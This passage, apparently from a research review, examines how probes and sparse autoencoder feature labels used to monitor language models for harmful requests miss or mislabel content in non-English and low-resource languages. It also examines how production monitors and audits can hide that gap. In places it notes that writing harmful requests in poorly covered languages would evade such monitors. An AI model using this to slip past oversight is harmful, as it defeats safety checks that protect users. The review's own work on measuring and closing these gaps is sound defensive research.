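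XSTest is also hard to translate because many of its safe prompts depend on English expressions. Its categories include words with two meanings ("execute a plan") and figures of speech ("kill time"). Spanish and French also use their verbs for "kill" in the second expression, so the translated prompt still sounds slightly violent. In a language without that idiom, a good translation would contain nothing violent and would be an easy negative, while a literal one might sound like a real threat. The hard condition therefore doesn't test quite the same thing in every language, and it could be either too easy or too hard in Swahili.

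Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on two sets that native speakers wrote or edited, including one with harmful prompts in Swahili. The best Gemma classifier had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.90 on each. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of harmful and harmless prompts that a classifier gets right. But neither set has matching harmless prompts, so they again used the easy ones from PolyRefuse. No test has yet combined good translations with hard negatives in a low-resource language.

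### Fertility and the Hindi exception

Tokenization is another possible cause. The correlation between fertility (tokens per English word) and the fall in AUROC is 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya. This may be because the model has to combine more pieces before it reaches the last token, where the probe reads the activations.

Hindi doesn't fit this pattern in Qwen. Its fertility (tokens per word) is slightly higher than Amharic's, yet its AUROC falls by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. Balani and Panda present Hindi as an exception in both models, but it is much less of one in Aya. Hindi needs 3.93 tokens per word in Aya and Amharic needs 8.06, so we would expect a smaller fall for Hindi.

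Resource level no longer reliably predicts the fall in either model once the analysis controls for chrF and fertility, and neither does fertility once it controls for chrF and resource level. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together. Fertility is a useful warning sign that a detector may fail, but the data don't show that it causes the failure.

### Matched prompts in five Indic languages

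Results are better in a model built for the languages tested. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an Indian reasoning model, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They used 100 harmful prompts, each matched with a harmless one, so a difference in topic is less likely to explain their results.

At layer 11, in the middle of the network, the direction from harmless to harmful prompts was almost the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indic languages and 0.95 among the Indic languages. But the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were farther apart in English (37.4) than in the Indic languages (22 to 25), and a probe was about seven percentage points more accurate in English.

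These figures can be converted into the measure that Oppong and colleagues used, because the retained share equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the two gaps:

0.90 × 22 / 37.4 ≈ 53%

0.90 × 25 / 37.4 ≈ 60%

The Indic languages retain more than half of the English signal, while most of the African cases retain less than 10%. The weaker signal would still lower scores for the Indic languages, which fits the threshold shift that Aziz and colleagues found.

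Kompella and Mahajan conclude that Sarvam-30B's weaker refusals outside English don't come from a failure to detect harm. This is good evidence for the languages they tested, but Sarvam's developers built the model for those languages, so it is little evidence about Amharic in a general model such as Qwen2.5. It does suggest that a model can represent harm in a language that makes up little of the web, if the developers make an effort to cover that language.

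### Reading the wrong layer

The same study points to another possible reason for the poor results with hard negatives. Kompella and Mahajan trained a probe to identify a prompt's language. Its accuracy was 99.6% at layer 1, fell to 40% at layer 11 and rose to 96% by layer 18, the last layer. Guessing among the six languages would give 17%. The middle layers therefore seem to represent the languages most similarly.

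Balani and Panda chose the layer where each probe worked best in English. For Qwen2.5, this was layer 13 of 28 with easy negatives but layer 23 with hard ones. If Qwen2.5 also separates languages again in its later layers, an English probe at layer 23 is less likely to transfer to other languages. A middle layer might have given a slightly lower score in English and a higher one in Swahili. Publishing the results for every layer would show whether it did.

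*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports a related effect in Qwen2.5 14B. At layer 30, which suited English, the harmful and harmless prompts formed much less distinct groups in the languages with little text. The measure was the silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones:

| Language | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.356 |
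| Belarusian | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 |

But the refusal signal was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40 in Bashkir and at layers 20 to 25 in Tajik, so a detector that reads only layer 30 could miss a signal that is stronger at other layers. The low silhouette scores also don't rule out a high AUROC, because the silhouette score uses every dimension of the activations, most of which have nothing to do with harm, while a probe can pick out the one direction related to it.

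### What larger models might change

Most of these experiments used 2024 models with seven to nine billion parameters. Balani and Panda also compressed theirs to four bits per weight to fit them on one modest graphics processor, which may have hurt performance in low-resource languages more than in English. Larger models may do considerably better, as they did in Karne's tests on Serbian. No one seems to have published a hard-negative test in a low-resource language on a model near the 2026 frontier, and outside researchers couldn't easily run one, because probes need a model's activations, which companies rarely share.

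## What monitoring built on labelled features would miss

A company that runs its own model can read the activations, so it could use SAE features to watch for harmful requests. An auditor can search a feature directory for labels such as "fraud" and inspect the features that fire. A monitoring system can raise an alert whenever one chosen feature fires. Engineers can also train a classifier on thousands of features at once and ignore their labels. A language gap would affect each use differently:

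| Use | What the label does | Where a language gap can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Label search | Decides which features the auditor inspects | A misleading or missing label, or a feature that doesn't fire |
| Single-feature alert | Decides which feature the system watches | A feature that doesn't fire, or fires too weakly to trigger the alert |
| Classifier on many features | Nothing | Features the SAE never learned, the languages in the classifier's training data, or its threshold |

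### Which uses exist in practice

Label search exists at least as a research tool. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They then read the labels of the ten most useful features in each of three Gemma 2 models to see whether the models relied on similar concepts, but cautioned that the wording of the labels limited any comparison. Karne describes auditors as relying on labels but doesn't cite a particular audit.

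In the same study, Gallifant and colleagues ran pictures through an image-reading version of Gemma, using an SAE trained on a text model. One feature, labelled "terms related to cloud computing and infrastructure", fired on 89 of 100 pictures of clouds. Someone who read only the labels might think the pictures showed data centres. The feature probably responds to clouds in both senses, but its label covers only the sense common in its text examples.

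Examples of single-feature alerts are harder to find. Karne mentions monitoring only as something a researcher might do with a label such as "deception" and gives no example of a working system. Companies publish little about their monitors, so some may use such alerts without saying so.

Classifiers built on many features are already in commercial use. The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses one to find personal data in messages to its AI agent, according to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, calls this the first known business use of SAEs to safeguard a language model.

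### How an overall figure hides the gap

Karne's miss rates give a rough idea of what an alert on one feature would miss. At layer 53, features fired on 92.7% of English paraphrases but on only 65.4% of the same content in Serbian Cyrillic. Suppose a company used such a feature as an alert, and 1% of the messages that should trigger it were in Serbian Cyrillic and the rest in English. The alert's recall, the share of those messages that it catches, would be

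0.99 × 0.927 + 0.01 × 0.654 ≈ 0.924

Overall recall would fall only from 92.7% to 92.4%, although the alert would miss Serbian Cyrillic nearly five times as often as English. Even if it caught no Serbian Cyrillic, overall recall would still be 91.8%.

A routine test would probably not reveal the problem. With 1,000 relevant messages, random variation alone would typically move the overall figure by about 0.8 points. Only about ten of the messages would be in Serbian Cyrillic, and the alert would have roughly a 9% chance of catching nine or ten of them and appearing to work as well as in English.

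The example also assumes that people who want to avoid detection write in the same languages as everyone else. If they learned about the gap and switched to Serbian Cyrillic until it made up 20% of the relevant messages, overall recall would fall to 87.2%.

These figures are only illustrative. The rates come from ordinary news and travel topics, so features for fraud or violence could perform better or worse. Karne's way of choosing features also inflates the English figure, so the true gap may be smaller.

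A working alert would also need to go off only when the feature fired strongly, because at layer 53, features fired on about 5% of unrelated sentences. If one message in 1,000 were relevant, an alert with that error rate would raise about 54 false alarms for every relevant English message it caught. If the feature fired more weakly in Serbian, as Sin and colleagues found for Hindi and Malayalam, requiring a stronger activation would increase misses more in Serbian than in English.

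### Combining several features

Monitoring several features could reduce the number of missed messages. Suppose an alert goes off when any of three features fires, and each feature misses 34.6% of the relevant Serbian Cyrillic messages. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same message only about 4% of the time (0.346³). If all three miss the same messages, perhaps because the model processes those messages poorly, the alert will still miss 34.6%. The real figure would probably be somewhere in between. The false alarm rate on unrelated messages could also rise from 5% to about 14% (1 − 0.95³).

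A trained classifier can do better by giving each feature its own weight. Goodfire built Rakuten's classifier on Llama 3.1 8B, which runs as a separate model alongside the one that answers users. The SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on English and Japanese web text. The classifier uses the feature activations to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of these. The team trained it on artificial messages to avoid using customers' personal data, then tested it on real ones.

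On real messages, with the two languages combined, this classifier found more of the personal data than classifiers trained directly on Llama's activations did. It matched a small fine-tuned language model at finding the exact boundaries of each item, but did worse when partial matches counted.

Goodfire tested the languages separately only on text that resembled the artificial training data. SAE features worked better than direct activations on Japanese alone and on mixed text, but not on English alone. This comparison of methods doesn't show whether the classifier catches as much in Japanese as in English. Goodfire also acknowledges that the Japanese test used a different SAE and a different version of Llama.

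The result is still good evidence that a classifier on SAE features can work outside English when its builders plan for the other language. But Goodfire wrote the account with its customer, and the account describes Japanese as "unsupported/low-resource" for Llama 3.1 8B, although Japanese has plenty of text online. Personal data may also be unusually easy to detect, because an email address, unlike a fraudulent request, looks much the same in any language.

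### Toxicity in other languages

Gallifant and colleagues tested transfer between languages more directly. They added up the activation of each Gemma Scope SAE feature over a whole text, recorded whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a classifier on these yes-or-no values to recognise toxic text. The table gives F1 scores for Gemma 2 9B. The last column shows roughly how many of the English classifier's top 20 features were also in the top 20 for the test language, calculated from the published overlaps.

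| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language | Features in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 8 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 7 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 4 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 2 |

The English classifier learned something that applies to Russian and Spanish, but it did worse than a native classifier in every language. In Chinese, it scored not far above the 0.5 that guessing would score on balanced data. An auditor who took the 20 best English features for toxicity would have had only about two of the 20 best for Chinese.

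The losses don't simply follow the amount of text online, since German lost more than Russian. Translating the texts into English hardly helped, raising the score for Chinese only from 0.592 to 0.593. If weak features in Chinese were the main problem, translation should have narrowed the gap. Perhaps the datasets differ in what they count as toxic, or the translations softened the insults. This interpretation is tentative because the study is inconsistent about whether the test text or the training text was translated. It also lists French among the dataset's languages but reports results for German.

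SAE features had no clear advantage over direct activations here. In the middle layer of the same model, SAE features scored 0.794 on average, and direct activations scored 0.792. None of the five languages is low-resource, and Gallifant and colleagues say that low-resource languages need further research.

Probes that read activations directly have given more encouraging results. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on text in one language and tested them on others, using English, French, German and Hindi, and found that language had no significant effect on accuracy.

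This model is much larger than most of those in the harm-detection studies, which may have helped. But GPT-4o wrote all the texts and rated how much was at stake, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases, so the test resembles the easy conditions in which other probes also transferred well. The probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but this result is not broken down by language. Many of these prompts depend on cultural knowledge. Two people who rated a sample of them as high- or low-stakes agreed only 58% of the time.

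### Whether tests of production monitors separate languages

Google uses probes that don't rely on SAE features to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. Its main results give error rates for nine kinds of test data, which differ in length, number of turns and type of attack, but don't break these rates down by language.

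Those results show how much a breakdown can reveal. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes below on short prompts and then tested them on attacks hidden in very long ones:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe, which gives tokens different weights | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Selected probe, which looks for the highest-scoring stretch of text | 8.6% | 3.0% |

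The three probes would have looked fairly similar if they had been tested only on short attacks. A change of language could affect a probe less than a change of length, or differently, but outsiders can't tell without separate results.

The way companies combine probes with larger models could also make a language gap worse. In the Gemini research, the probe classifies most requests and sends only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. A request with a very low score is treated as harmless without a second check. If a harmful Khmer request scored very low because the probe was trained mostly on English, the larger model would never receive it, even if it could process Khmer well.

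A single target for false alarms can also hide differences. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also combines probes with separate classifiers, and sets its systems to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Suppose 1% of the conversations were in one language and a system wrongly refused 5% of those. It could still meet the target by refusing about 0.05% of the rest, a rate about 100 times lower. These percentages are invented, but the overall rate alone could not rule out such a difference.

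### The errors to expect

Researchers have observed some of the likely errors, while others are inferences from how labelling and monitoring work:

| Error | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Missed content | Features miss ordinary Serbian sentences more often than English ones | Features for harmful topics do the same, and do worse in languages with less text |
| False alarms | Features sometimes fire on unrelated sentences | Rates are higher in some low-resource languages |
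| No label | Some features never fire in the sample used for labelling | Features for rare languages are especially likely to be among them |
| A label such as "foreign text" | Some labels name only a script or unspecified symbols | Such labels sometimes hide a more specific concept |
| False reassurance from a clean audit | No documented case in these studies | Auditors mistake a feature's silence for the absence of a problem |

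Features that fire on almost any text in one language could cause false alarms. Suppose most of the Khmer messages in a classifier's training data are harmful. The classifier can then score well by treating Khmer as a sign of harm, but it will later flag ordinary Khmer messages. If all the Khmer training messages are harmless, it may learn the opposite and miss harmful ones.

A vague label can hide a feature from an auditor. If a feature responds to fraud in Khmer, but the explainer can't read the examples and labels it "Khmer text", a search for "fraud" won't find it. The auditor may find an English fraud feature instead and assume that it covers every language.

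Even a well-labelled feature says less by its silence in Serbian than in English. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a message concerns a certain topic, checks the matching feature and finds that it didn't fire. With Karne's miss rates, and a 95% chance that the feature stays silent on an unrelated message, the remaining chance that the message concerns the topic is:

English: (0.1 × 0.073) / (0.1 × 0.073 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.8%

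Serbian Cyrillic: (0.1 × 0.346) / (0.1 × 0.346 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 3.9%

The same features may fail repeatedly, so checking more messages may help less than it would if misses were independent. Karne's confidence intervals were wider when they allowed for several results coming from the same feature, which suggests that misses cluster in particular features. An auditor relying on one of those features could check hundreds of relevant Serbian messages and detect almost none of them.

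## Changing the pipeline to cover more languages

Researchers could change the pipeline so that features miss fewer languages, or at least so that labels include the languages their features miss. They could train the SAE on other text, choose the examples differently, score each language separately or use another kind of explanation. Several of these changes require few resources, but hardly anyone has measured whether they improve labels.

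### Training the SAE on more languages

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes pairs of SAEs, for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, that differ only in the languages of their training text. One SAE in each pair was trained only on English Wikipedia, and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. Most of the 21 have plenty of text online, but the list also includes Maltese, Afrikaans and Tibetan. Each language makes up 4.8% of the multilingual text, whereas Serbian, for example, makes up roughly 0.25% of web pages.

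The paper lists each training corpus at 2.1 billion tokens, but 30,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens use only about 123 million, or six million per language. The smallest Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on four billion. Because the training was short, each SAE took only about three hours on one H100 graphics processor.

The study tested the SAEs by steering, which means changing a model's activations to control its output. The model received an English sentence and an instruction in another language, such as German, to translate it. The researchers then tried to make it answer in a third language, such as Arabic, by changing the feature activations f:

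f′ = f + α (f̄_target − f̄_other)

Here f̄_target is the average of f over text in the chosen language, f̄_other is the average over the other languages, and α is a fixed strength. The table gives the results at the layer where each model translated best, with COMET as the measure of translation quality.

| Model and layer | SAE | Answers in the chosen language | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 21 languages | 54.38% | 73.55 |
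| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | English only | 52.19% | 73.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | Gemma Scope | 45.04% | 61.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 21 languages | 56.97% | 73.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | English only | 60.92% | 71.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Llama Scope | 0.10% | 2.72 |

The multilingual SAE was slightly better on both measures in Gemma. In Llama, it gave better translations but produced the chosen language less often. It also produced the chosen language less often when Llama wrote summaries at layer 15, at 30% of the time compared with 44% for the English-only SAE. *Multilingual Steering by Design* concludes that multilingual SAEs consistently do better on both measures, but its tables don't support this for Llama.

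Both new SAEs beat the public suites at these layers, though Gemma Scope did better than either at layer 32. The English-only SAE had nearly all of this advantage, so multilingual text can't explain most of it.

Steering results are also weak evidence about labels. An SAE could represent "Tibetan text" well, and so steer the model into Tibetan, while its "heavy rain" feature still failed on Tibetan sentences about rain. The study didn't score any labels, but its SAEs are public and FLORES+ covers all 21 languages. Someone could therefore run Karne's miss-rate test on both SAEs of a pair to see how much of the gap comes from the SAE's training text.

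Training on balanced text probably makes an SAE worse for English, because an SAE trained on 95% less English may learn fewer fine distinctions in it. The steering results can't show how large this loss is.

### Choosing examples by language

Andrylie and colleagues drew their activating examples from text in 15 languages, with 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each. They showed GPT-4.1 the 40 strongest examples for each of their 540 language-specific features. The run cost about $50, with $5 for writing the labels and $45 for scoring them. At that rate, an SAE with 16,384 features would cost about $1,500 to label and score.

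The table gives the average detection scores. Precision is the share of the scorer's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of activating passages that the scorer recognised.

| Language of the features | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Portuguese | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| French | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Bulgarian | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
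| Hindi | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Turkish | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Vietnamese | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Russian | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Spanish | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Thai | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Italian | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Korean | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| English | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

English has the lowest accuracy, so these scores don't rise with the amount of text a language has online. Some of the English features respond to style, such as conversation or formal prose, which may be harder for a scorer to recognise than a language. Some averages also come from very few features, only five for Spanish. Because every feature in the table fires mainly in one language, the scores don't show whether a label such as "heavy rain" holds in all 15 languages.

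Recall is low in most languages because GPT-4.1 labelled features from only the strongest examples, while the test included weak ones. For example, two Korean features fire on nearly every Korean text in the sample, but GPT-4.1 labelled them as being about King Sejong, the Joseon Dynasty and the invention of the Korean alphabet. The scorer recognised only 4% of the activating passages for one and 6% for the other.

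The multilingual sample contributed to this error. Part of it repeated the same sentences in every language, and the eight strongest examples for one of these features were all versions of two neighbouring sentences about King Sejong and the alphabet, in seven languages. The examples shown to an explainer can therefore span many languages but vary little in content. Allowing only one version of each sentence among a feature's examples would prevent this.

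Andrylie and colleagues used 40 examples for each label but didn't control how many came from each language. Sampling by language would set a quota. Taking five examples from each of 15 languages would require 75, while a limit of 40 would allow two per language, with ten left over. Showing GPT-4.1 the larger set would be affordable, since it would raise the cost of writing all 540 labels from $5 to about $9.

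The sample would also need enough text in each language to fill the quotas. Ten million tokens divided equally among 15 languages would give each one about 667,000 tokens, or 20,800 passages of 32 tokens. If one passage in 1,000 is about heavy rain, each language would have about 21 passages about it. If a sample of the same size instead matched each language's share of web pages, Serbian would have about 800 passages, with probably one or none about heavy rain. For a concept 100 times rarer, even equal shares would usually provide no examples in a given language, so researchers would need to search more text or look for the concept deliberately.

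An unfilled quota would be useful information. If the sample has 21 Serbian passages about heavy rain and the feature fires on none of them, the software could record that beside the label. But quotas could make some labels worse by adding weak examples from languages in which a feature hardly fires. Paulo and colleagues found that a wider range of examples improved some labels but left the explainer with only a vague pattern for others.

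Some examples also need better formatting. In the Korean passages that Andrylie and colleagues published, several characters appear as question marks in diamonds because the tokenizer had split them into pieces that can't be displayed separately. If GPT-4.1 received the passages in this form, its input was damaged. Software could mark whole words instead of pieces, and measure the length of a passage in words rather than tokens.

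### Scoring each language separately

A label's usual score averages over a sample dominated by English. Giving 15 languages equal weight would already make failures easier to see. A label that led the scorer to the wrong answer on every Serbian passage would lose up to 6.7 points, rather than a quarter of a point. But passages picked at random would rarely test the labelled concept, so a better procedure would use translations of the same sentences:

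1. Collect about 100 sentences that clearly contain the labelled concept, and some unrelated ones to measure false alarms.
2. Translate them into each language, have native speakers check the results, and use software to produce any second script.
3. Run every version through the model and the SAE, and record whether the feature fires on any token.
4. Calculate the miss rate on the concept sentences for each language and script.
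5. Publish the rates with the label, and name the languages that nobody has tested.

This procedure differs from Karne's test in three ways. The sentences are known to contain the concept, whereas it was absent from about two in five of the misses that Karne inspected. The feature can fire anywhere in the sentence, not only at the last token. The way the features were chosen gives no language an advantage. A feature that responds to only part of its labelled concept would miss many English sentences too, so readers would need to compare each language's rate with the English rate.

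For the invented "heavy rain" feature, the published result might look like this, with equally invented numbers:

| Language and script | Sentences missed out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 3–12% |
| Russian | 15 | 9–23% |
| Serbian, Latin | 24 | 17–33% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 33 | 25–43% |
| Khmer | Not tested | – |

An auditor could then see that an inactive feature is weaker evidence that the concept is absent from a Serbian text than from an English one, and that nobody knows how strong that evidence is for Khmer. The intervals for the two Serbian scripts overlap, but both rows use the same sentences, so a sentence-by-sentence comparison could detect a smaller difference than comparing the intervals can.

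Estimating a rate for one feature requires far more sentences than estimating a rate for features in general. At layer 53, Karne had only about two and a half sentences per feature. General-purpose translation datasets are also too small for most concepts. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions heavy rain, FLORES-200 would contain about two such sentences.

Checking the translations would be the main expense. Karne paid native speakers $125 to $200 to check 200 pairs of sentences, or roughly 60 cents to a dollar per pair. At those rates, checking 100 sentences in 15 languages would cost about $940 to $1,500 per concept, compared with nine cents for an automatic label and its score. That is too expensive to do for every feature in a directory but realistic for a few dozen concepts that matter for safety. All the features about fraud could share one set of sentences.

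Karne proposes a version that takes less work, in which a labelling system flags features that fire inconsistently on equivalent texts. It could use machine translation, and nobody would have to decide which concept a sentence contains. But some flagged features would be working properly, such as those that respond to spelling. Karne also proposes drawing the strongest examples from several languages, but has not validated either idea.

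### Explanations that need fewer examples

Other kinds of explanation don't rely on a search for activating examples, so they avoid the shortage of Serbian or Khmer passages in the sample. They have dependencies of their own:

| Kind of explanation | Needs activating examples? | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Output-based description | Not for the list of tokens, though some systems combine it with examples | The tokenizer's vocabulary |
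| Weight-based account | No | The tokenizer's vocabulary |
| Natural language autoencoder | No | The text used to train it |

**Output-based descriptions** list the tokens that a feature makes more likely. Andrylie and colleagues produced such lists for their language-specific features, two of which have a King Sejong label. The one in layer 12 promotes "Kim", "Korea", "Seoul" and "Hyundai", which point to Korea in general and describe the feature better than its label does. The one in layer 10 promotes tokens including 当, "Petty" and "Touch", which don't help explain the feature. Andrylie and colleagues didn't test whether adding the lists would improve their labels.

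**Weight-based accounts** also look at what makes a feature fire. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate two scores for each feature i and token t:

input score = eᵢ · vₜ

output score = norm(dᵢ) · uₜ

Here eᵢ is the feature's row in the encoder table E, dᵢ is its direction in the decoder, and vₜ and uₜ are the token's input and output vectors. The function "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before it predicts a token. A high input score means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature promotes the token. The calculation needs no text sample or explainer.

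Liu and Deng then checked whether a feature's top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and whether a few tokens had much higher scores than the rest. When they used output scores, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed all three tests. The share depends on the cut-offs they chose, but a language model that judged a sample of features without seeing the test results agreed closely with those results. Switching off a feature that had passed usually changed the score of its top token much more than switching off a comparable feature that had failed.

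One of these features promotes "your" along with the Thai, Lithuanian and Korean words for it. Its list therefore shows that it covers several languages, which 40 English examples would not have shown. But the spelling test works against such features, because "your" and 당신 share no characters. A feature whose top tokens meant "rain" in ten scripts could fail that test even though its meaning was clear.

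The vocabulary is a bigger limitation for poorly covered languages. A token list can contain a Thai word only if the tokenizer has a token for it. For Shan or Santali, many entries would be fragments of characters, and even a Serbian word can lack a single token. Tokenizers get their vocabularies from samples of text, so these methods still favour languages that are common in those samples.

They also work less well in the layers where features are most likely to cross languages. In Gemma 2, the share of features that passed was lowest in the middle of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, input scores were informative mainly in the first third of the layers, while output scores improved towards the last layers. Liu and Deng report these shares by model and layer, not by language.

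Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, use two language models. One turns an activation vector into a written explanation, and the other is trained to rebuild the vector from that explanation. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. An auditor could apply the first model to an activation vector from a Khmer message without first finding a feature or a label. The vector also contains information about the language, so the explanation might mention that the message is in Khmer.

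Neuronpedia's developers found that the first model can also describe a single SAE feature when given the feature's direction instead of a real activation. Nobody yet knows why this works, since the model probably never saw such directions in training. The explanations can also drift from the feature's original label. In an experiment with 45 features, a researcher translated directions from one model's activation space into another's before getting explanations for them. The explanation for a feature labelled "food and recipes" was about preparing mushrooms, which would look convincing to anyone who hadn't seen the label.

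Karne argues that these autoencoders have the same problem as ordinary labels, because an explanation can be accurate on the kind of input used to build the system and wrong on other kinds. If their training text was mostly English, their explanations of activations on Khmer text could be fluent but wrong. No published test seems to measure their accuracy by language, so it would be premature to treat them as a solution.

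### What these changes leave unsolved

Someone who speaks the language still has to check the tests. Karne found two native speakers of each language through personal contacts. The English pair agreed perfectly on the sentences both had checked. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the Russian pair reached 0.87 and the Serbian pair 0.63. When both people corrected a sentence in different ways, Karne chose a version based on whether the sentence's number was odd or even, which was impartial but didn't select for the better translation. Qualified speakers of Tigrinya or Shan would probably be harder to recruit, and two people would be a weak safeguard against mistakes.

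Translated tests also leave out local expressions. Scammers writing in Khmer may use phrases that wouldn't appear in a translation from English, so a feature could have a low miss rate in the test and still fail on real messages. Native speakers could write the test sentences instead, but the sentences would no longer match across languages, and a higher miss rate in one language might mean that its sentences were harder. A good test would probably include both kinds of sentence and report the results separately.

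If the explainer handles Khmer poorly, researchers could translate the examples into English first, but the explainer would then lose the original words and the marks that show where the feature fired. It might describe the topic of a passage when the feature responds to a particular Khmer suffix. Showing the original and the translation side by side would preserve more information but make the prompt longer. The scorer would need the translations too.

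The hardest case is a model that itself represents the concept poorly, as Gemma 2 2B probably does with many concepts in Malayalam. An auditor could notice a problem from a per-language miss rate, but couldn't tell from it whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE failed to capture it. A probe trained on Malayalam activations might distinguish the two, if its test included hard negatives. If the probe worked, developers could use it as a monitor or train a better SAE. If it failed even with plenty of good training examples, they would probably have to improve the model's Malayalam.
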